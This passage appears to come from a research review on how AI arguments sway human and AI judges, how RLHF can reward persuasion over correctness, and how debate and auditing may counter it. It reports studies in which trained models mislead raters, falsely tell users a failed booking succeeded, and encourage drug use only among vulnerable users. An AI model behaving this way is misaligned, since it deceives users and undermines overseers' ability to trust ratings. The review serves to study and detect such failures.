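Claude's arguments did not change how well people told right answers from wrong ones, but made them much readier to accept whatever it argued for. The change in c is almost the same as the −0.39 that plain justifications produced in JUPE's AI judges. The match is this close partly by luck, since the tasks have little in common and averages hide differences between people. A second study, with DeepSeek v3, also gives a c of −0.39, but there d' fell from 1.37 to 1.17. If half of the answers Claude defended were right, overall accuracy would fall only from 70.2% to 68.8%, so an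 audit of accuracy would miss most of the change here too.

People grew warier of Claude when it argued for wrong answers, and their agreement with it fell by 1.58 points per question. Their agreement did not fall significantly when it argued for right answers.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. For each student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth tested how far the student still relied on it.

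When students had felt unsure about the fifth question and nobody had told them which answers were right, they switched to the assistant's answer 88% to 90% of the time. Students this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. Neither the assistant's record nor the truth of its answer made a difference.

A harder version used questions that students had answered correctly with 95% confidence. On these questions, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% of students after four honest conversations and 48% after four misleading ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When students learned the right answer after every conversation, it persuaded 67% after honest conversations and 21% after misleading ones. Feedback therefore made students harder to mislead when the assistant had a bad record, but easier to mislead when it had a good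 one. Neither effect applies to a rater who never learns which answers were right.

Jones and colleagues also tried a one-line hint that named an answer as correct. Without feedback, it persuaded only 16% to 19% of students to give up a confident right answer. Most of a conversation's effect therefore came from its arguments rather than from deference to an AI's verdict.

Knowledge helped students to some extent. On the first question they discussed, which was always one they had felt confident about, GPT-4.5 won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

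### Correcting false beliefs and creating them

The best evidence that AI can shift beliefs for the better comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered the particular evidence each person gave. In data on 2,044 participants that Costello and colleagues corrected in September 2026, belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who changed their minds overwhelmingly credited tailored facts, evidence and logic.

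A model can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1, and the ordinary version had similar effects in both directions. Large shifts were more often toward the truth, since 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

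Participants also rated the AI, so this study is closer than most to the case of a judge scoring an AI's output. They rated the strength of the arguments for the conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against them at 3.84, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. Part of the gap may come from sycophancy, because participants had picked theories they found partly believable and the AI arguing against a theory had to contradict them.

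Telling the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading effect to 4.55 points and left the correcting effect at 10.98. The UK study found that invented evidence added nothing, but its models were defending political positions, most of which can be supported with true facts. Far fewer true facts support a false theory. Grading factual answers is more like the false-theory case, so checking an answer's claims one by one should remove some of its power to mislead, though not all, because selected true claims can also mislead.

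### From attitude points to scoring errors

A judge who must accept or reject an answer turns a belief into a yes or no, and a modest average shift can then change many verdicts. Consider an illustrative example. A group of judges rate how likely an answer is to be right, their ratings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20, and each judge accepts the answer if the rating is above 50. With an average rating of m, the share who accept is

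Φ((m − 50) / 20),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. An average of 45 gives Φ(−0.25), or 40%. If an explanation raises every rating by 10 points, the average becomes 55 and the share is Φ(0.25), or 60%. When the answer is wrong, the correct rejection rate has dropped from 60% to 40%. When it is right, the same shift has removed a third of the incorrect rejections.

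Near the cut-off, each added point of belief raises acceptance by about two percentage points. The 6.1 points from GPT-4o's short message would raise acceptance from 40% to 52%. The 2.32 points from selecting replies would add between four and five percentage points, and the 0.63 points for commercial models would add just over one.

The effect of a 10-point shift on acceptance depends heavily on the judges' initial ratings. If their average is 20, the shift raises acceptance only from 7% to 16%. If their ratings are closer together, with a standard deviation of 10, moving the average from 45 to 55 raises acceptance from 31% to 69%. The risk is greatest for answers that judges are unsure about, because one persuasive paragraph can change many of their verdicts in the same direction.

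The example also assumes that everybody moves by the same amount, which is not true of real people. Some observed figures are still similar in size. In the 2026 contests with human experts, AI moved opinion by about 14 points on average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders.

Giving a verdict is an action, and people's actions do not always follow their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, those that most increased support for the petition were no better at getting signatures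 (a correlation of 0.05). An auditor should therefore measure changes in verdicts directly where possible, and use the conversion from attitude points only as a rough guide.

### Are the effects small?

This evidence can be read as reassuring. Most of the political effects are below 15 points, under conditions that favour the AI: paid participants, long conversations and a model persuading as effectively as it could. People mostly respond to information, and most of the information was accurate. They are harder to fool about things they know, and most of the change in their opinions fades within a year.

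Even small persuasive effects can influence training, as long as some outputs reliably score higher than others. A reward model used to choose among a dozen drafts found such a difference in politics, where people already hold views. On factual questions that people were unsure about, one short conversation changed most of their answers, regardless of which answer was true. Persuasion can therefore have a modest influence on the public and still be a strong enough signal for training, especially on questions near the limit of what a rater knows.

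Expert graders differ from these participants in ways that could make the effects smaller or larger. They know more about the subject, have time and written criteria, and are there to find faults. They can also look things up, whereas Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues barred outside sources. Graders can be warned too, which helps somewhat according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). All of these differences should make the effects smaller.

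On the other hand, a grader has no political loyalty to defend on a question about chemistry or code, and may have no opinion before reading the answer. Developers also want ratings on problems that are hard for people, where even a specialist may be in the same position as the unsure students. None of the experiments above had specialists grade answers in their own field, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. The quiz takers and the students are the nearest substitutes, and their beliefs moved much further than the political averages.

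## Reward models built from human ratings

When a finished answer misleads the person rating it, the error affects one score. In RLHF, a reward model is trained on such ratings, and it carries the error over to its scores for outputs that nobody reads.

A rater may prefer a wrong answer to a correct one because the wrong answer contains an invented statistic that the rater believes. The training data record which answer the rater preferred, but not why. A reward model trained on many such comparisons gives higher scores to answers with statistics, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy to include more of them, even when no real ones exist. This can happen without the policy intending to mislead anyone.

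### How a small bias grows

A slight preference among raters can turn into a large change in the policy. The widely used Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of raters preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose raters choose a persuasive wrong answer over a plain correct one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

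Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training affects such a difference. The usual objective favours high rewards but penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to the correct one by 60 to 40, and the policy starts by giving the wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one otherwise, a β of 5 raises the wrong answer's share to 46%, and a β of 10 raises it to 86%.

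Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, but their algebra holds for any feature that raters favour. They also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, responses that agreed with the user got a higher average reward than responses that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

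Training can make a feature more common even when the reward doesn't depend on it, if the feature tends to occur in outputs that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from "another person" in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. A confident style that usually accompanies correct answers could similarly become common in wrong ones.

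### How much of the gain is real

We can use a simple model to estimate how much of a rising score comes from better outputs. Suppose each draft's score is the sum of its quality and its sway, the part of the score that comes from persuading the rater regardless of quality. Suppose also that quality and sway are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_s. Someone generates 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

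The best of 16 draws from a normal curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score is √(σ_q² + σ_s²), so the expected gain in score is 1.77 times that. Quality and sway contribute to this gain in proportion to their variances:

gain in quality = 1.77 · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_s²)

gain in sway = 1.77 · σ_s² / √(σ_q² + σ_s²)

| Spread of quality (σ_q) | Spread of sway (σ_s) | Gain in quality | Gain in sway | Sway's share of the gain |
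|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 86% |

*Expected gains from keeping the best of 16 drafts, calculated from the formulas above.*

In the first row, most of the gain from selection is a real gain in quality, even though the rater is open to persuasion. In the last row, the rater is just as easy to persuade, but the drafts hardly differ in quality, so selection mostly finds the most persuasive one. The ideal solution to reinforcement learning gives the same shares as picking the best of 16, raising average quality by βσ_q² and average sway by βσ_s².

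Late training is the risky stage. At first, some of a policy's drafts solve the problem and others fail, but training favours the better drafts and the differences shrink. Eventually the policy gets many questions right every time and some hard ones wrong every time. On both kinds of question, choosing between drafts can't improve correctness, but the drafts may still differ in how convincing they are. Soubki and colleagues derive the general rule that a trait changes in a training step by its covariance with the factor by which that step changes each output's probability, so selection cannot change a trait that doesn't vary between outputs.

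Training will also make outputs differ less in how much they sway the judge. But correctness has a ceiling and persuasion has no obvious one, so the model may keep finding new ways to persuade after it can no longer become more correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a late collapse of this kind in an experiment that used an AI judge as the source of reward. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise.

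Quality never falls in the table, because quality and sway are independent there. It can fall if more persuasive drafts tend to be worse, but only once quality varies less than sway. If the correlation between them is ρ, the gain in quality is proportional to σ_q² + ρσ_qσ_s, which is negative when ρ is below −σ_q/σ_s. Quality can't fall in the first row, where ρ would have to be below −2, but it would fall in the last row for any ρ below −0.4. The same correlation can therefore be harmless early in training and make outputs worse later.

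### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI's influence on raters' beliefs can grow more when they cannot see what they are rating. For example, an agent that installs software or browses the web does most of its work where raters can't see it. Lang and colleagues give the most precise analysis of this case.

They start from two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate of the outcome exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. They then compare the policy that looks best to raters with the policy that is truly best, and define two ways in which the first can fail:

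- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better to raters than the truly best policy does, and its average overestimation error is larger.
- **Overjustification:** the policy is truly worse than the best one, and its average underestimation error is smaller. It has given up real value to correct the rater's low opinion of it.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. Spending the full hour on last week's work gives the adviser a more accurate picture but leaves no time for planning.

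If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, then at least one of these failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the rater's average overestimation, minus the rater's average underestimation. So if one policy looks better than another but is really worse, the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

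An auditor who counts only accepted wrong answers will miss overjustification, because it makes the rater's beliefs more accurate. The auditor has to measure the drawbacks of informing the rater, such as long logs, unnecessary explanations, or time taken from the task.

Lang and colleagues also tried a remedy, which is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater can see and believes. In four simulated versions of the software-installing task, standard RLHF never found the best policy and the adjusted method found it three times. They put one of those three down to luck. The remaining failure shows a limit that more data would not remove. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so ratings of the log cannot reveal how much the rater would mind the hiding. The method also requires the developer to know the rater's beliefs, which differ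 from person to person. (Experiments with hindsight feedback change what the rater sees instead.)

### Training on users' approval

Some developers also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of this in which language models played the users. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, on the users' ratings without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem, since the ratings themselves reflect what users came to believe.

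In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Users' beliefs about the booking came only from the assistant, as the shopper's belief about the television did.

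Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations from the training data if it judged the assistant's behaviour harmful. This stopped the lying, but the assistant learned a less obvious way to avoid a thumbs down. It steered users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The most worrying result for an auditor comes from simulated therapy conversations in which 98% of users gave good ratings only to responsible advice, and 2% gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It told them apart by cues in the background information about each user, and the effect persisted when that information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. Encouragement raised the score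 only with those users, so a model that could recognise them could raise its score by encouraging them without lowering its score with other users.

These users already wanted approval for what they planned to do, so this is closer to sycophancy than to a belief shift. But the mechanism doesn't require users to want approval. If some users believe false claims more readily than others, training can teach the model to identify them in the same way.

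This behaviour does not show up in average scores. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently than before training. Mixing safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The results probably overstate the risk from paid raters. A policy usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This protection is weaker when raters hold the conversations themselves, because what they write reveals something about them. Williams and colleagues also chose settings where they expected trouble, and no real users took part. In a related case from a real product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering (*Do Large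 Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

### An experiment with human raters, and its critique

Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported the best-known direct test with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025). They trained models on two tasks with checkable answers and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a story and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

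Wen and colleagues used two reward models for reading-comprehension questions. One imitated people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This resembled what raters did, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

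| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All rating errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

*Results from Wen and colleagues. Changes in approval are in percentage points.*

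Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward model, and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each reading question had two options, so both versions of the reading model gave the same wrong answer and differed only in how they argued for it.

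The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on their tests, but its faulty programs could pass every test a rater wrote. One that did so passed only 26.8% of the full set. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not getting lazier.

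Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found serious problems in the reading task. The training program cut each story to 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories and estimated that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the story. When they ran the original code themselves, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

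A reward model without access to the story has no way to favour the right answer. In terms of the selection example, the score did not depend on quality, so training could raise it almost only by swaying the judge.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and improved the prompts. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

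A further run separated some of these changes by using the new model and prompts with shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. However, changing the model or prompts was enough to remove the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so Chandna and colleagues go too far in attributing that pattern entirely to the missing text.

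Their critique has other limits, most of which they state themselves. They reran only one of the three set-ups. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat the training, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off descriptions explained most of the effect there. They also ran no study with people, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. If raters still accepted 70% of them, the better accuracy alone would reduce accepted errors from about 35 to 20 in every 100 answers.

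Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defended the missing information as deliberate. The team argued that real raters do not have time to check every claim against a long article, so a reward model without the article stands in for them. The team also said that training software commonly shortens texts, and that they had not instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so.

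This defence is reasonable as an account of a deliberately weakened supervisor, but it fits badly with the paper, which describes the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention that the reward model lacked the story. The defence also does not explain why the policy needed a shortened story, since developers normally want the model in training to have enough information to answer.

The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. People with the story in front of them did accept more wrong answers after training, and the rerun does not affect that result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness in a control run, accuracy improved and false positives rose much less, which points to the reward as the cause. So training against a reward that cannot check correctness can produce outputs that mislead real people. How often ordinary RLHF does this,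 with a competent reward model and complete inputs, remains open. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support from a marketplace task, where RLHF raised the share of top ratings to more than 80% and also made unverified claims and other misleading language more common. On political questions, the increases in such language were only about 4% to 10%.

### What an auditor should log

Reward rose in both the original reading experiment and the corrected one, so the reward curve alone would not have distinguished them. An auditor also needs a fixed set of prompts with independently checked answers, kept out of training. At regular points during training, raters judge the policy's outputs on these prompts, and the auditor plots their approval next to the share of outputs that are correct. If approval keeps rising after correctness levels off, the extra approval is probably sway.

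The selection example suggests a warning sign that takes less effort to check. For each prompt, the auditor samples several drafts and records how much they differ in correctness and in reward. If the drafts are all right or all wrong but their rewards still vary widely, training on that prompt is selecting for something other than correctness. That may be something useful, such as clarity, so a person should read the drafts with the highest and lowest rewards for these prompts. It also helps to track features that might persuade, such as the number of quotations or factual claims per answer, from the start of training.

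The auditor should break down false positives by how long the rater had and which sources the rater could open. If extra time reduces them, raters were missing errors they could have found. If only access to the source reduces them, giving the same raters more time would not help. With 100 wrong answers per group, a difference of 23 points, like the one with the general reward model, stands out clearly from chance, but reliably detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 400 per group. As in any test of a judge, the auditor should also record rejections of right answers.

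The log should also record the exact text that the policy, the reward model and the rater each received, after any shortening. In the reading experiment, the policy received the first 482 tokens of the story, the reward model received none of it, and the rater received all of it. For systems that learn from users, the auditor should also report results by type of user, because a failure that affects only 2% of users barely changes the average.

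## Debate before a human or AI judge

Raters in RLHF usually compare two or more answers to the same prompt, and nobody points out their errors. In debate, an opponent points out an answer's errors before the judge decides. Debate doesn't make the judge harder to persuade, so it depends on Irving and colleagues' expectation that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one.

### What an opponent adds

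A simple model shows how much depends on that expectation. If the judge gives the right answer probability p, the log-odds of that answer are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%. If the case for the right answer raises the log-odds by h, the case for the wrong answer lowers them by m, and a judge who reads both adds the two effects, then a debate changes the log-odds by h − m.

Suppose the right case raises the judge's log-odds on the correct answer by h = 1.5, and the wrong case lowers them by m = 1. A judge who starts at 50% ends at 82% after reading only the right case, at 27% after only the wrong one, and at 62% after a debate. If h and m are both 1, the judge stays at 50% after a debate instead of falling to 27% after reading only the wrong case. An opponent therefore limits how far a wrong case misleads the judge, even when both cases are equally persuasive, but debate makes the judge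 more accurate only when the right case is more persuasive.

To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single adviser who argues for one answer without an opponent. Researchers usually assign this consultant the right answer only half the time, so the judge cannot infer the truth from which answer the consultant defends. Any overall movement towards the consultant's answer is therefore the effect of one-sided argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also call it a weak baseline, because half of the advice is wrong by design. A fairer test of debate also measures how well the judge does without help.

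The theory applies to debaters that have trained against the judge until neither can gain by changing strategy. Theorists hope that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. For long arguments, they propose recursive debate, in which the debaters split a problem into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. A dishonest debater may still split a false claim into so many steps that an honest opponent cannot find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol meant to prevent this. Most of the experiments below test a simpler setup, in which the debaters were told to win but were not trained against the judge.

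Some evidence suggests that AI models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded four models' positions on 145 moral and opinion questions and then had them debate. The models won more often when they defended their own positions, although another AI model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. These questions have no right answers, so the result doesn't show that models argue more persuasively for the truth, and a debater that believes a wrong answer would have the same advantage.

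### When debaters can quote a hidden text

The first encouraging results came from reading comprehension. The debaters had a story that the judge could not see, and could show the judge short quotations from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. When judges of debates were wrong, they had ended the debate after one round in 25% of cases, and the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition in 29%.

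Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Most of the mistakes in debates happened because the honest side had picked poor quotations.

In these experiments, the honest debater could produce evidence that the judge lacked and could trust, much as a rival assistant could show the television shopper the specification sheet. The results therefore don't show whether judges can spot a bad argument when no such evidence exists.

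Kenton and colleagues tested debate with an AI judge on two kinds of task. In some, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In others, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images, the debaters and the judge had the same material. The judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. When the text was hidden, the judge was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone, but not more accurate than a judge who could read the text. When the debaters and the judge had the same material, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone.

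Their transcripts suggest why. In 11 of 12 debates on a logic task where the judge chose wrongly, the judge's own errors in logic caused the failure. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the point.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a developer would use it. In consultancy, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong answers. When the AI faced an opponent, judges were somewhat less likely to accept a right answer but much better at rejecting a wrong one.

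### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Each judge marked a claim true or false, read and took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again.

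Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the 4.7-point gap could be chance. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5. Rahman and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as a greater benefit for mainstream judges. The published abstract also covers climate claims and reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

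In the consultancies, a single consultant arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong one. But consultants arguing for the wrong answer still persuaded 51% of the judges who had started with the right one. In the terms of the small model, h was larger than m, as debate requires.

### Counting corrections and corruptions

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. The pairs cover ten subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for research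 and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements over five experiments. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate, or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments, in three turns of at most 100 words. In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy experiment, with 80 people, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

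These net figures combine corrections, where a judge switches from the wrong answer to the right one, and corruptions, where a judge switches from right to wrong. If 20 judges switch each way, accuracy stays the same even though 40 have changed their answers. An auditor should measure the two separately, dividing corrections by the number of judges who were wrong at the start and corruptions by the number who were right.

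| Experiment | Right before | Right after | Corrections | Corruptions | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro, debate | 38 of 92 | 53 | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 77% |
| Carro, consultancy | 41 of 80 | 39 | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 48% |
| Rahman, debate | 283 of 448 | 314 | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 75% |
| Rahman, consultancy | 275 of 448 | 269 | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 60% |

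*Counts reconstructed from the percentages in Carro and colleagues (2026) and Rahman and colleagues. The last column is explained below.*

In both studies, consultancy corrected wrong judges about as often as debate did. Debate led to higher net accuracy because it misled far fewer of the judges who had been right. This suggests that the opponent in a debate helps mainly by stopping judges from abandoning right answers. A developer who looked only at net accuracy might instead conclude that debaters explain things better than consultants.

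The counts also show that random guessing doesn't explain the debate group's improvement in Carro and colleagues' study. The group started below 50%, so guessing the second time would have raised its accuracy too, but it would also have made about half of the right answers wrong, and only 4 of 38 changed. The consultancy group's answers look more like guesses, because judges who were right at first switched at nearly the same rate as those who were wrong.

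The sample is still small. Debate judges finished nine points above consultancy judges, a gap that chance could easily produce. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference in corruptions, 11% against 44%. Participants who began with a false general belief about the subject, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% correct, so most were still wrong after the debate.

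Correction and corruption rates also show which judges are likely to benefit. Write a for the judge's accuracy at the start, g for the correction rate and k for the corruption rate. Accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − k) + (1 − a)g,

which is higher than a only if a is below g / (g + k). This is the break-even figure in the table. At the rates Carro and colleagues found for people, debate helps a judge who starts below 77% and harms one who starts above it, because a good judge has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. Better judges may well have better rates too, so the figure is only a guide.

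Confidence is a less reliable guide to whether a judge has learned anything. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. After a debate, though, more confident people were more often right. In a pool of debate judges who were 61% accurate overall, those with confidence of 85 or above were 75% accurate, but they made up only 28% of the pool.

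In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the original question before reading the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to other questions on the subject, but chance could explain the difference.

### AI judges gain less

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The models started out much more accurate than people, probably because their training data contained the facts.

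| Judge | Accuracy before → after | Corrections | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

*AI judges with no added beliefs, from Carro and colleagues (2026). Counts reconstructed from percentages.*

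Only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's loss is not quite significant (p = .068), and its accuracy fell slightly more with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Debate turned about 10% of Claude Sonnet 4's right answers into wrong ones, the same share as for people. People gained overall because most of them had started out wrong, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 started with 162 right answers and 28 wrong ones, of which debate corrected only 5.

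Three small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell by smaller amounts that were not significant. Much of the poor performance came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. In the 2025 experiment on moral questions, where the debaters spoke in turn, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second. An auditor therefore has to show an AI judge every debate in both orders where the format allows it, because otherwise the test may measure the effect of the arguments' order instead of their content.

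Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. Debate hardly changed GPT-5.2's overall accuracy, which went from 51.5% to 52.5%. However, accuracy rose from 86% to 99% for judges with a true belief and fell from 17% to 6% for those with a false one, as debate pushed them further towards the belief in their prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4% to 20% with a false belief. These judges had instructions both to answer from the given viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so some of the changes may reflect how a model follows conflicting instructions.

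People may have gained more because, as Carro and colleagues suggest, debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would also explain the earlier results with a hidden text. But information cannot be the whole explanation for people, because consultants also supplied facts and the judges' accuracy did not change. The difference in ability between judge and debater may also matter. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where debate was part of training, a weaker judge benefited more from an extra round of rebuttal.

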